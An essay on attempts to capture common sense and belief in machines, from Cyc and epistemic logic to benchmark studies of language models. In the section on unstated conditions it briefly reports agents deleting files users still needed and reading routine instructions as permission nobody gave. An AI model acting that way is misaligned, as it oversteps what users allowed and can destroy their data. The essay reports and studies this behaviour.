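Douglas Lenat spent almost 40 years trying to write down common sense as facts. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), he loved to tell how a computer program had diagnosed his rusty Chevrolet with measles in the 1980s. The program had rules about reddish spots but none to prevent it from diagnosing a car with a disease. In 1984 Lenat left Stanford to head AI research at an industry consortium in Texas, where he founded Cyc.

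Cyc's name is short for "encyclopedia", but the team soon decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks don't print such facts, because stating them to another person would be confusing or insulting. Lenat planned to enter them by hand until Cyc had enough of them to learn from ordinary text. After learning what people had written, Cyc would run its own experiments.

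In one early mistake, Cyc used the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts to derive that a melted bronze statue is still a statue. A reader commenting on *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recalls another mistake from a television documentary. Cyc treated an electric shaver in a man's hand as part of the man, but it also had the fact that people have no electrical parts, which raised the question of whether he was still a person while shaving. Each mistake takes only a formula or two to correct, but nobody saw that the formula was needed until the program went wrong. Winograd and Flores thought programmers discover most of what they encode this way.

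### Microtheories

Around 1990 the team rewrote Cyc in a more expressive logic, and eventually sorted its assertions into local contexts called microtheories. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in 1991 that a very large knowledge base only needed to be consistent within each part, and probably could not be consistent as a whole. With microtheories, "Ronald Reagan is president" can be true in a context for the United States in 1985 and false in one for 1995.

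Microtheories inherit from one another. The formula genlMt(A, B) means that whatever holds in B also holds in A, so it is a simple kind of lifting axiom. In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026), an online discussion that Sowa began, the former Cyc engineer Doug Foxvog explained that a microtheory for a novel can inherit ordinary science and add facts that are true only in the story, along with a theory of magic if the story needs one. He also explained that rival theories go into separate microtheories, so one project can reason with relativity and another without it.

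Foxvog also criticised the company's later decision to move many statements about what kind of thing an individual is into the base that every microtheory inherits. He wrote that he himself is not human in all possible worlds, and that Bilbo Baggins is not a hobbit in all of them. Even the experts who built Cyc disagreed about which facts hold everywhere.

By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some 50 levels down the hierarchy, and choosing the right one for a new fact could easily take a trained specialist several minutes. Anyone starting a project also has to choose which microtheories it will inherit. Microtheories keep incompatible facts apart, but here a person judges which facts are relevant, and Dreyfus's regress started from that judgement.

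### Forecasts and results

Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work, according to Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025). Liu concluded that the project had failed.

| Year | Lenat's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Cyc will know enough by 1995 to learn by reading, and by about 2000 nobody will consider a computer without it | In 1995 people were still entering its knowledge by hand |
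| 1995 | Cyc will start learning by itself within ten years | In 2006 a system that turned English into Cyc's notation got about half the sentences right |
| 2001 | Cyc will have 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | It had about 30 million two decades later |
| 2016 | The general knowledge base is essentially done | In 2023 staff still checked each new assertion by hand |

The last forecast appeared in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Stanford Magazine reports that Cyc's clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, and that Ramanathan Guha, who built contexts into Cyc, thinks techniques rooted in it have touched most people's lives. Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries had been in the knowledge base before the project began. This is the best sign that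 the general knowledge was useful, although the figure is Lenat's own. The clinic's staff entered queries in a restricted English and clicked on the interpretations Cyc offered.

### Why it fell short

One explanation is that writing facts by hand was too slow. Liu's totals work out to 15,000 assertions per person-year, or about $7 each. In 2001 Lenat put a typical person's knowledge at 100 million assertions. At the same rate, the missing 70 million would take another 4,700 person-years, or 470 people working for ten years. Many engineering projects cost more. But nobody knew how large the stock was. In 1989 the Cyc team judged that a million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense, which implies a total of a billion. Two years later, Lenat expected 10 million to be enough for Cyc to start learning. Estimates that differ so much suggest that the list had no obvious end, which is also how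 Wittgenstein saw the certainties people take for granted.

Weak inference was also a problem. Lenat wanted a language in which people could state claims about other people's claims and intentions. No program can draw every valid conclusion in a language that expressive, so Cyc came to rely on more than 1,000 specialised inference programs. The most general one was so slow that in 2007 the team found Cyc ran faster without it. When Cyc failed to answer a question in time, staff often asked a human expert how to solve it and added the method to Cyc. Lenat had held that intelligence needs no control structure beyond knowledge, and this practice counts against that view. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, called Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone, though he sells such a framework and never managed to use Cyc.

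The plan depended on Cyc gaining common sense by reading. But to translate an English sentence into a formula, a program has to choose the right sense of each word, which already takes common sense. Lenat believed that the hand-written part would be enough for Cyc to read on its own, but it never was. In his last paper, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, he granted that chatbots often understood English better than Cyc did, and proposed combining the two kinds of system.

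Dreyfus's explanation, that the background does not consist of facts at all, fits this record, but so do the others. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, published no systematic evaluation that could distinguish between them. Lenat believed that a machine can learn only if it already knows a great deal, and he dismissed learning from raw text as a hope for a "free lunch". The success of language models refutes that belief, since they learned from raw text and do much of what he wanted Cyc to do.

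### A shared resource instead of a finished one

Some researchers in the logical tradition still want a store of written knowledge. More than 50 of them met at a workshop in 2025, and *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) defines the resource they want as a body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. The resource could use any suitable notation, including unambiguous English, and engineers would install its modules as easily as software libraries. Each piece of knowledge would come with a record of its source and the context in which it applies, since most knowledge is not true everywhere. In biomedicine, for example, a drug may raise a gene's activity in one context and lower it in another.

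Their example of an unsolved problem is a pair of sentences, "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol". A program might store both with a single relation:

contains(bottle, wine)

contains(wine, alcohol)

Suppose the program also has the rule that if one thing contains another, somebody can pour the second out and leave the first behind. The rule works for the bottle, but nobody can pour the alcohol out of a glass of wine. A programmer can replace "contains" with two relations, one for containers and one for ingredients, but the program must then decide which relation a new sentence expresses. Chaudhri and colleagues write that people usually settle this from context and that current formal theories of basic knowledge have no similar mechanism. Bar-Hillel's example of the word "pen" raised the same difficulty in 1960, and 65 years of work on formal notation had not removed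 it.

The proposal is more modest than Cyc. It acknowledges that neural networks did much to advance many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and speech understanding. It argues that written knowledge is better where the rules are available and errors have serious consequences, as in calculating income tax, and that nobody can guarantee when a language model will use what it has learned. That argument still holds, but another of its examples, that people easily outdo chatbots at basic arithmetic, is out of date. The proposal focuses more on the conventions contributors should follow than on the ideal notation. Such a resource would depend on a community to maintain it, which fits Wittgenstein's view of formal languages better than Lenat's hope for a machine that needs no further help.

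### Sentences in pairs

Tests can check whether a system has common sense without examining how the system stores it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles named after Terry Winograd. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* gives a standard example: "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two versions differ by only one word, so counting which words occur near each other gives a program little help. As with Bar-Hillel's pen and inkstand, readers rely on what they know about sizes.

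Guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge gives a score of 50%. The first system to beat chance, in 2018, answered 57.1% of the original 285 examples correctly, only about 20 more than by guessing. A year later, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a language model with extra training for the task reached 90.1%, about the same as people. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) called their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Once most systems score near the top, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Lenat had often treated the challenge as a test of real understanding, but Cycorp never published a score for Cyc.

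The result is what one would expect if text contains the background knowledge. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can exploit flaws in the puzzles without knowing anything about trophies. Requiring an explanation with each answer would make that harder, but it would make the answers harder to mark. The puzzles are also limited because their designers decide what the commonsense answer is. Few people would dispute the answer about the trophy, but designers can be wrong about what everybody knows.

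### How much people share

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting, who also worked on the 2025 proposal, and the sociologist Duncan Watts measured how far people agree on 4,407 claims, from plain facts to proverbs. Each of 2,046 people rated 50 claims, saying whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would. On this measure, common sense requires both agreement and awareness of the agreement.

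One claim was that experience is imperative to run a country. Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree. The calculation has three steps:

- Consensus is the gap between the two sides as a share of the raters: (19 − 3)/22 = 73%.
- Awareness is the share who predicted the majority correctly: 21/22 = 95%.
- The claim's score is the square root of the product: √(0.73 × 0.95) = 83%.

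Plainly worded facts about the physical world scored highest, so the facts people share most are the kind Lenat collected. Age, gender and politics made surprisingly little difference.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all accept the same set of claims. They define "pq common sense" as the share q of the claims that a share p of the people hold in common. It was rare, because most groups were small or agreed on few claims. According to *Commonsensicality*, an explanation from their laboratory, CSSLab, nobody rated all the claims, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers. The real ratings cover only about 1% of the possible pairs of person and claim, so the finding about groups depends on how accurate those predictions are.

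If it is right, there may be no single stock of common sense for a team to write down, but people may still share a background. Wittgenstein distinguished agreement in opinions from agreement in form of life, and a survey measures opinions. Two people who disagree about a proverb can still queue, take turns in conversation and hand each other scissors handle first. Many of the most important certainties would also seem too silly to include in a questionnaire.

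Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same two questions to 35 language models and scored each on how often its answers matched the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants, and Claude 3 Opus scored higher than about a third.

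They also treated each model as a simulated population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 90%, they counted 90% of its simulated people as agreeing. They then compared the scores of the 4,407 claims in each simulated population with the scores among the real participants. The highest correlation was 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the real participants correlated at 0.60, so that is about the most a model could be expected to reach.

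The test rewards typical opinions more than knowledge. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the claim that 80% of success is showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it got credit for awareness but none for consensus. Nine of the 21 people who rated the claim also disagreed. Flan-T5-XXL, a small and fairly old model, did about as well as GPT-4, and the scores had no significant relation to which models users preferred. Most of the 35 models are now several generations old. The results show that a model can do well on Winograd schemas and still be a poor guide to how opinion is distributed.

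### Norms in ninety societies

What people think acceptable also differs between societies. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional common sense in India, looks for knowledge that at least 70% of a cultural group share and that people learn by taking part in the culture, not at school. The study used GPT-4 to pick out suitable topics from an anthropological reference work. A model can evidently name areas where such knowledge exists, but it may still be wrong about what people in a given place expect.

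Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested that directly in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. An earlier survey had asked more than 25,000 people in 90 societies to rate 150 scenarios, each combining one of 15 behaviours, such as laughing or kissing, with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

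All four models made the societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, their estimates had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model recovered that difference when prompted in either English or Arabic.

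The models did best on kissing and flirting and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. Lenat similarly remarked that nobody prints what everyone takes for granted. If both are right, text is a much better source for norms that people argue about than for norms they follow without comment. This pattern is the section's best evidence for Dreyfus's side, but the prompts may not have brought out everything the models learned, and few people could estimate such ratings for 90 societies either. An earlier study found that language models estimate everyday norms in the United States more accurately than most people do.

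### Requests with unstated conditions

Knowing a norm is different from acting on it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports this gap for culture, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, looked for it in everyday tasks. They had 16 models act as agents on a simulated phone or computer and gave them 205 requests, each with an unstated condition. For example, a user who asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean files that have no backup, and a user who turns on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment may still want emergency calls to get through. The agent could have discovered each condition by checking the device first.

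The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the conditions in 48.3% of the scenarios. This is a poor estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also required at least one model to pass, so none of the tasks was impossible. An author and two other experts judged whether users generally share each expectation, but three people can agree on an expectation that many others don't hold. Stronger models have appeared since, but in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had still read routine instructions as permission that nobody had meant to give.

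## Whether belief can be recorded as sentences

An agent that deletes a user's only copy of a document has misjudged what the user took for granted. To avoid this by formal reasoning, the agent would need to reason with sentences about the user's beliefs, and perhaps about what the user expects the agent to believe. Haas thought an agent's beliefs were sentences stored in its head, and a stored sentence can be about somebody else's beliefs. Logicians have worked out in detail how such sentences would behave.

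### Operators for knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic, which began with the work of the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in the 1960s, adds operators for knowing and believing to ordinary logic. K(a, p) means "a knows that p", and B(a, p) means "a believes that p". Two axioms connect the operators to each other and to the facts:

K(a, p) → p

K(a, p) → B(a, p)

According to these axioms, whatever people know is true, and they believe it. Nobody knows that whales are fish, for example, however many people believe it. Most systems add that people know whatever follows from what they know:

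(K(a, p) ∧ K(a, p → q)) → K(a, q)

They also include a rule that everybody knows every theorem of logic. Each assumption looks harmless by itself, but together they lead to logical omniscience:

1. Ana knows A, the axioms of set theory that a certain long proof uses.
2. The proof derives T from A, so "A → T" is a theorem of logic.
3. Everybody knows the theorems of logic, so Ana knows that A → T.
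4. Ana therefore knows T.

T could be Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trouble comes from the usual interpretation of the operators, in which Ana believes p if p is true in every state of the world that her beliefs leave open. A theorem of logic is true in every state, so she automatically believes it.

Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which are the sentences in its belief base, from its implicit beliefs, which are whatever is true in every state compatible with that base and with the common ground. For example, on an American radio show about personal finance, the host, Harry, told a caller that a certain retirement account was open only to people without a company pension. The caller said that his company had one, and Harry replied that the caller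 was not eligible for 1981. The caller already had both premises, so the conclusion was among his implicit beliefs. Harry's remark made it explicit, which would have been pointless if people were logically omniscient.

Real people draw easy conclusions from their beliefs but miss hard ones, so they fall somewhere between Lorini's explicit and implicit belief. Under Lorini's definitions, an agent can explicitly believe "p and q" without explicitly believing p, while its implicit beliefs include every theorem.

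### Meeting at the usual place

Two friends, Ana and Ben, agree to meet "at the usual place". They usually meet at a café, or at a nearby fountain when the café is closed. Today the owner has put up a notice that the café is closed. Let p be the proposition that the café is closed. Ana can count on finding Ben at the fountain only if she knows enough about what he believes.

| Level | What has happened | What Ana still doubts |
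|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each has read the notice alone | Whether Ben has read it. If not, he will go to the café. |
| 2 | Each has also seen the other reading it, without being noticed | Whether Ben saw her reading it. If not, he may go to the café to find her. |
| 3 | Their friend Carla has privately told each of them that the other saw them | Whether Ben knows that she saw him. If not, he may expect her to look for him at the café, and go there. |

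Write E(p) for "everyone believes p", which here means B(ana, p) ∧ B(ben, p). The first row of the table gives E(p), the next gives E(E(p)), and so on. Carla could carry messages all day, and each one would add a level and leave a new doubt of the same kind. Logicians therefore define common belief as the whole endless series:

C(p) = E(p) ∧ E(E(p)) ∧ E(E(E(p))) ∧ …

Nobody has infinitely many separate beliefs about a café, and most people lose track after three or four levels. Yet if Ana and Ben had read the notice together, they would have gone to the fountain without a second thought. In 1969 David Lewis explained why. Walker (1992), in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue*, restates his idea as a schema with three conditions, which in this case are:

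- Ana and Ben both have reason to believe that they are reading the notice together.
- Reading it together indicates to both of them that both have reason to believe this.
- Reading it together indicates to both of them that the café is closed.

Ana can see that the café is closed and that Ben is in the same position as she is, so he has the same reason to believe it and to believe that she does. She could work through further levels of belief about each other's beliefs if a doubt arose, but she never has to, because one public event supports them all. Walker describes the schema as moving information out of people's heads and into their surroundings.

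The notice indicates the same thing to both Ana and Ben only if Ana can assume that Ben reads notices as she does and would draw the same conclusion about the fountain, and the schema does not state this assumption. Lewis acknowledged that people must credit one another with similar background information and standards of inference. A formula can name the shared event, but what the event indicates depends on agreement in how people respond, which Wittgenstein thought underlies agreement in opinions.

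### Why people repeat themselves

Walker found that callers and host on the radio show often repeated what both already accepted, which they would have no reason to do if they only needed to add new propositions to the common ground. A caller named Ray asked whether his mother's income meant he could not claim her as a dependent. Harry said that it did. Ray said "It does", and Harry answered, "Yup, that knocks her out."

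In Walker's model, an utterance at first supports only a hypothesis that the listener has understood it. The hypothesis rests on several assumptions, including that the listener was paying attention, heard the words, and took them to mean what the speaker meant. The listener's next remark provides evidence for these assumptions. Walker ranks evidence from weakest to strongest as hypothesis, default, inference, linguistic, and physical.

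| Listener's next remark | Attention | Hearing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uh huh" | Linguistic | Default | Default |
| Repeats the words | Linguistic | Linguistic | Default |
| Paraphrases them | Linguistic | Linguistic | Linguistic |

A belief is only as strong as the weakest assumption it depends on. Ray's repetition showed that he had heard Harry, but it was still only a default assumption that he had understood. When another caller said that his wife had no siblings, Harry showed that he had understood by replying, "Your wife is an only child."

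Understanding is also different from accepting. Ruth, another caller, checked that Harry wanted her to put $15,000 into a certificate for two and a half years, and then said, "Gee. Not at my age." Walker proposes that people must show disagreement as soon as they notice it, so a listener who raises no objection is assumed to have accepted what was said, unless stronger evidence later shows otherwise.

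Walker considered whether the repetitions were really questions. Among 171 redundant remarks from 24 conversations, 50 were followed by a confirmation such as "that's correct". None were followed by a denial, which would be strange if they were questions. The sample comes from a single show, and the explanation covers only about 30% of the remarks. Even so, it explains how two people come to share a belief and how they notice when they don't, which the endless series cannot.

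### A lecture in formulas

Ana and Ben's habit of going to the fountain is a small social practice, an accepted way of doing things that the participants share. Dignum (2018), in *Interactions as Social Practices*, tried to formalise whole practices so that a software agent could use them to plan. A formula gives each practice a name and fifteen elements, including its roles, places, purposes and norms. The example is a lecture, in which one gesture has two meanings:

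countsas(lecture, raise(student, hand), question(student))

countsas(lecture, raise(lecturer, hand), start(lecture))

These formulas capture the kind of difference Wittgenstein found between the two uses of "Five slabs". Dignum defines expectations through common belief. If everyone believes the lecturer has noticed a raised hand, everyone expects the lecturer to stop talking. An agent attending the lecture therefore doesn't have to reason about each person's mind. It can sit down, raise a hand if it has a question, and leave at the end.

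One norm is that students are quiet while the lecturer talks. Dignum writes it as F(s, talk(l), ¬talk(s)), where s is a student, l is the lecturer, ¬ means "not", and F marks what is forbidden. The formula therefore forbids students to be quiet while the lecturer talks. This is presumably a slip, which anyone familiar with lectures would easily correct, but a program would enforce the formula as written.

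Dignum also assumes for simplicity that practices are given and fixed, and leaves aside how people create and maintain them. An agent can therefore predict that students will be quiet and classify talking as a violation. The formalism does not cover the frowns and complaints by which people maintain the norm, or how a class might gradually abandon it.

### Reasons, dispositions and commitments

Even a correct list of a person's beliefs would leave something out. McCarthy denied that a state of mind is adequately described as "the set of propositions that he believes". At the time of writing, he believed that George Bush was president of the United States. His state of mind also included his reasons, which were that the day's news had called Bush president and that Bush was unlikely to have died or fallen seriously ill since. McCarthy proposed to record the reasons along with the belief:

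believe(president(U.S.A.) = George.Bush, because …)

Reasons matter when beliefs have to change. Suppose two people believe the café is closed, one because of a notice and the other because it is Monday. If the notice turns out to be a week old, only the first should reconsider. A program that stored only the sentence "the café is closed" for both people could not tell them apart. McCarthy wanted a program to keep the reasons in an outer context and use the sentence without them in an inner one. When the program left the inner context, it would have to attach reasons to any new conclusion.

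McCarthy's formula ends in three dots, and it is hard to see where a complete version would stop. He trusted the newspaper, and the reasons for that trust would eventually lead to hinge propositions, such as "the world did not begin this morning," which people rarely give as reasons for anything.

Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a set of tendencies rather than an entry in a list of sentences. Someone who believes that a café is closed tends to go elsewhere, to say "closed" when asked, and to be surprised to see customers inside. A person may have only some of the tendencies that go with a belief. A woman on a glass skywalk may have read the inspection reports and tell everyone that it is safe, yet step back from the glass because she still expects it to give way. A list can only include or omit "the skywalk is safe", whereas a dispositionalist can describe which of her tendencies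 fit that belief and which do not.

For those who follow Brandom, a belief can also be a commitment that other people hold someone to. This makes better sense of logical omniscience. Someone who asserts the axioms of set theory has not thought of every theorem, but she must accept any theorem that a critic proves from them or give up an axiom. The operators of epistemic logic describe a person's commitments better than her thoughts. On this reading, though, the record is in the scores that other people keep, not in her head.

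### Belief and fact in language models

Language models have no belief base that researchers can read, so researchers have had to test them through their outputs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether 15 models separate belief, knowledge and fact. Their test, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, although half of the claims are false.

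A later version covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, judged plain facts correctly about 91% of the time. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. For someone else's belief, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

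In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), researcher James Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to.

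The difference between "I" and "Mary" suggests another explanation. Wittgenstein observed that "I believe it's going to rain" is used much like "It's going to rain", whereas "Mary believes it's going to rain" reports her state of mind. A model that responds to "I believe that X" by checking X is treating the words as people usually mean them. It is still wrong, because it was asked about the user's belief, not about X, but it may have no trouble keeping track of that belief.

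The evidence supports this explanation. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the task with ten newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. This reversal would be expected if the models were checking facts, because a user who doubts a true claim is the one who needs correcting. Part of the gap for "vaguely remember" may not be a mistake, since people arguably cannot remember something that isn't true.

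Nguyen and Salim also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. On false claims, answers that followed a fact-check were right 25.1% of the time, and the rest were right 75.8% of the time. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, they added an instruction that either forbade or required it. For verbs such as "believe" and "think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when they required it. A model that needs only one extra sentence to answer correctly could already represent the user's belief. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, and it covered only single exchanges.

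### Common ground with a chatbot

Acknowledging what a user has just said is the simplest part of building common ground. A chat provides something like Lewis's shared situation, because the user and the model both have the transcript, and the user can see that the model is responding to it. The situation is only partly shared, since developers often add instructions that the user never sees, and in a very long conversation the model may no longer have the beginning. A model can also produce Walker's signals by paraphrasing a request before acting on it, which shows the user how it has interpreted the words. KaBLE does not test whether models do this when it matters, or whether they detect when a user paraphrases their answer incorrectly.

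More research has examined whether models can track what characters in a story believe. In the standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look. According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), studies have commonly found that models respond to what a character could have seen, but less reliably than people, and that small changes to a story can mislead them. Larger models do better. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) looked inside models and found that they use the same slot for a simple belief and for a belief about a belief, such as what Anne thinks Sally thinks. A model may therefore not need a separate record for each level of the series that defines common belief.

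### Asserting what one does not believe

Common ground also depends on what people reveal about themselves when they speak. G. E. Moore noticed that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implied. Someone who reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet implies no such belief, so the reading is not absurd.

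*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences. Like people, the models generally rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than contradictions. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, the share of these sentences that the models accepted rose by 53 percentage points when the models wrote out their reasoning and by 40 when they did not. For ordinary sentences, acceptance rose by 6 points with written reasoning and 15 without.

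The researchers then checked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. They asked each model what a speaker in a given state of mind could say, and which states of mind could lead someone to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers should match if a model understands a sentence by considering who would say it, but they sometimes didn't. For example, when asked what a woman could say if she has evidence of rain but still believes that it is dry, the models answered only that it is not raining. Yet when they were given the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," they accepted that she might say it. Having the models reason in writing made mismatches more frequent. The models often recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it, and some named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning.

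Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Their results are the clearest evidence that a model can describe a norm of assertion without applying it consistently, but they are not decisive. People who find the sentence absurd may not reason about speakers either, and the researchers did not test people on the part that compares speakers with listeners.

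### One number behind many answers

A dispositionalist would want to know whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 different outputs, including a probability, a decision and responses to bets.

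If a model's beliefs are coherent, these answers should be consistent with one another. Suppose a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if not. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third, so a model that puts the probability at 60% should accept it, with an expected gain of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

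For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models often changed their decision when the same choice was presented as a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A short statement can therefore report a model's belief well, even though nobody has found the belief stored as a sentence.

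Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability more than once after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning, so some of what a model believes belongs to a particular conversation and not to the model in general. The test covers only questions with two possible answers. The researchers also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that models have beliefs.

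### Reading beliefs from internal states

The sceptic might look for beliefs inside the network. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to detect from a network's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true. But *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model that knows something from people who learn something by examining the model. People can learn about past droughts from a tree's rings, but the tree believes nothing. A belief must represent the world, and it must also be defective if it is false.

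Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects that the model has learned about.
- Coherence: it does not, for instance, mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it represents truth in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
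- Use: the model relies on it when producing answers.

Accuracy is not enough to show belief, because a probe might detect what most people say instead of what the model treats as true. Coherence is not enough either, because a consistent work of fiction is also coherent. The use requirement comes closest to what philosophers mean by the "belief box". Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on one subject and apply it to another. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts on which belief depends on behaviour, because a system could behave as a believer does without any single inner representation of truth.

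Probes usually give a yes-or-no result, but newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. Suppose an agent is about to delete a file and such a tool outputs, "The agent believes that the file has a backup." The sentence omits how confident the agent is, which Smolin and Wilder's number would capture, and whether it checked for a backup or assumed there was one, which McCarthy would want recorded. The agent might also be considering the possibility without relying on it. English may lack a word for what the agent represents, if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that some of a model's concepts are alien. A fuller translation could add some of this, but somebody would still have to interpret it.

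Just as Lean's checker cannot confirm that a formula means the same as an English sentence, no checker can confirm that an English sentence means the same as a pattern of activity. Researchers can test a translation indirectly by changing the pattern so that the tool prints "The agent believes that the file has no backup" and seeing whether the agent then keeps the file. If it does, the translation is good enough to predict the agent's behaviour. The sentence is still not an assertion by the agent, so the user cannot hold the agent to it.
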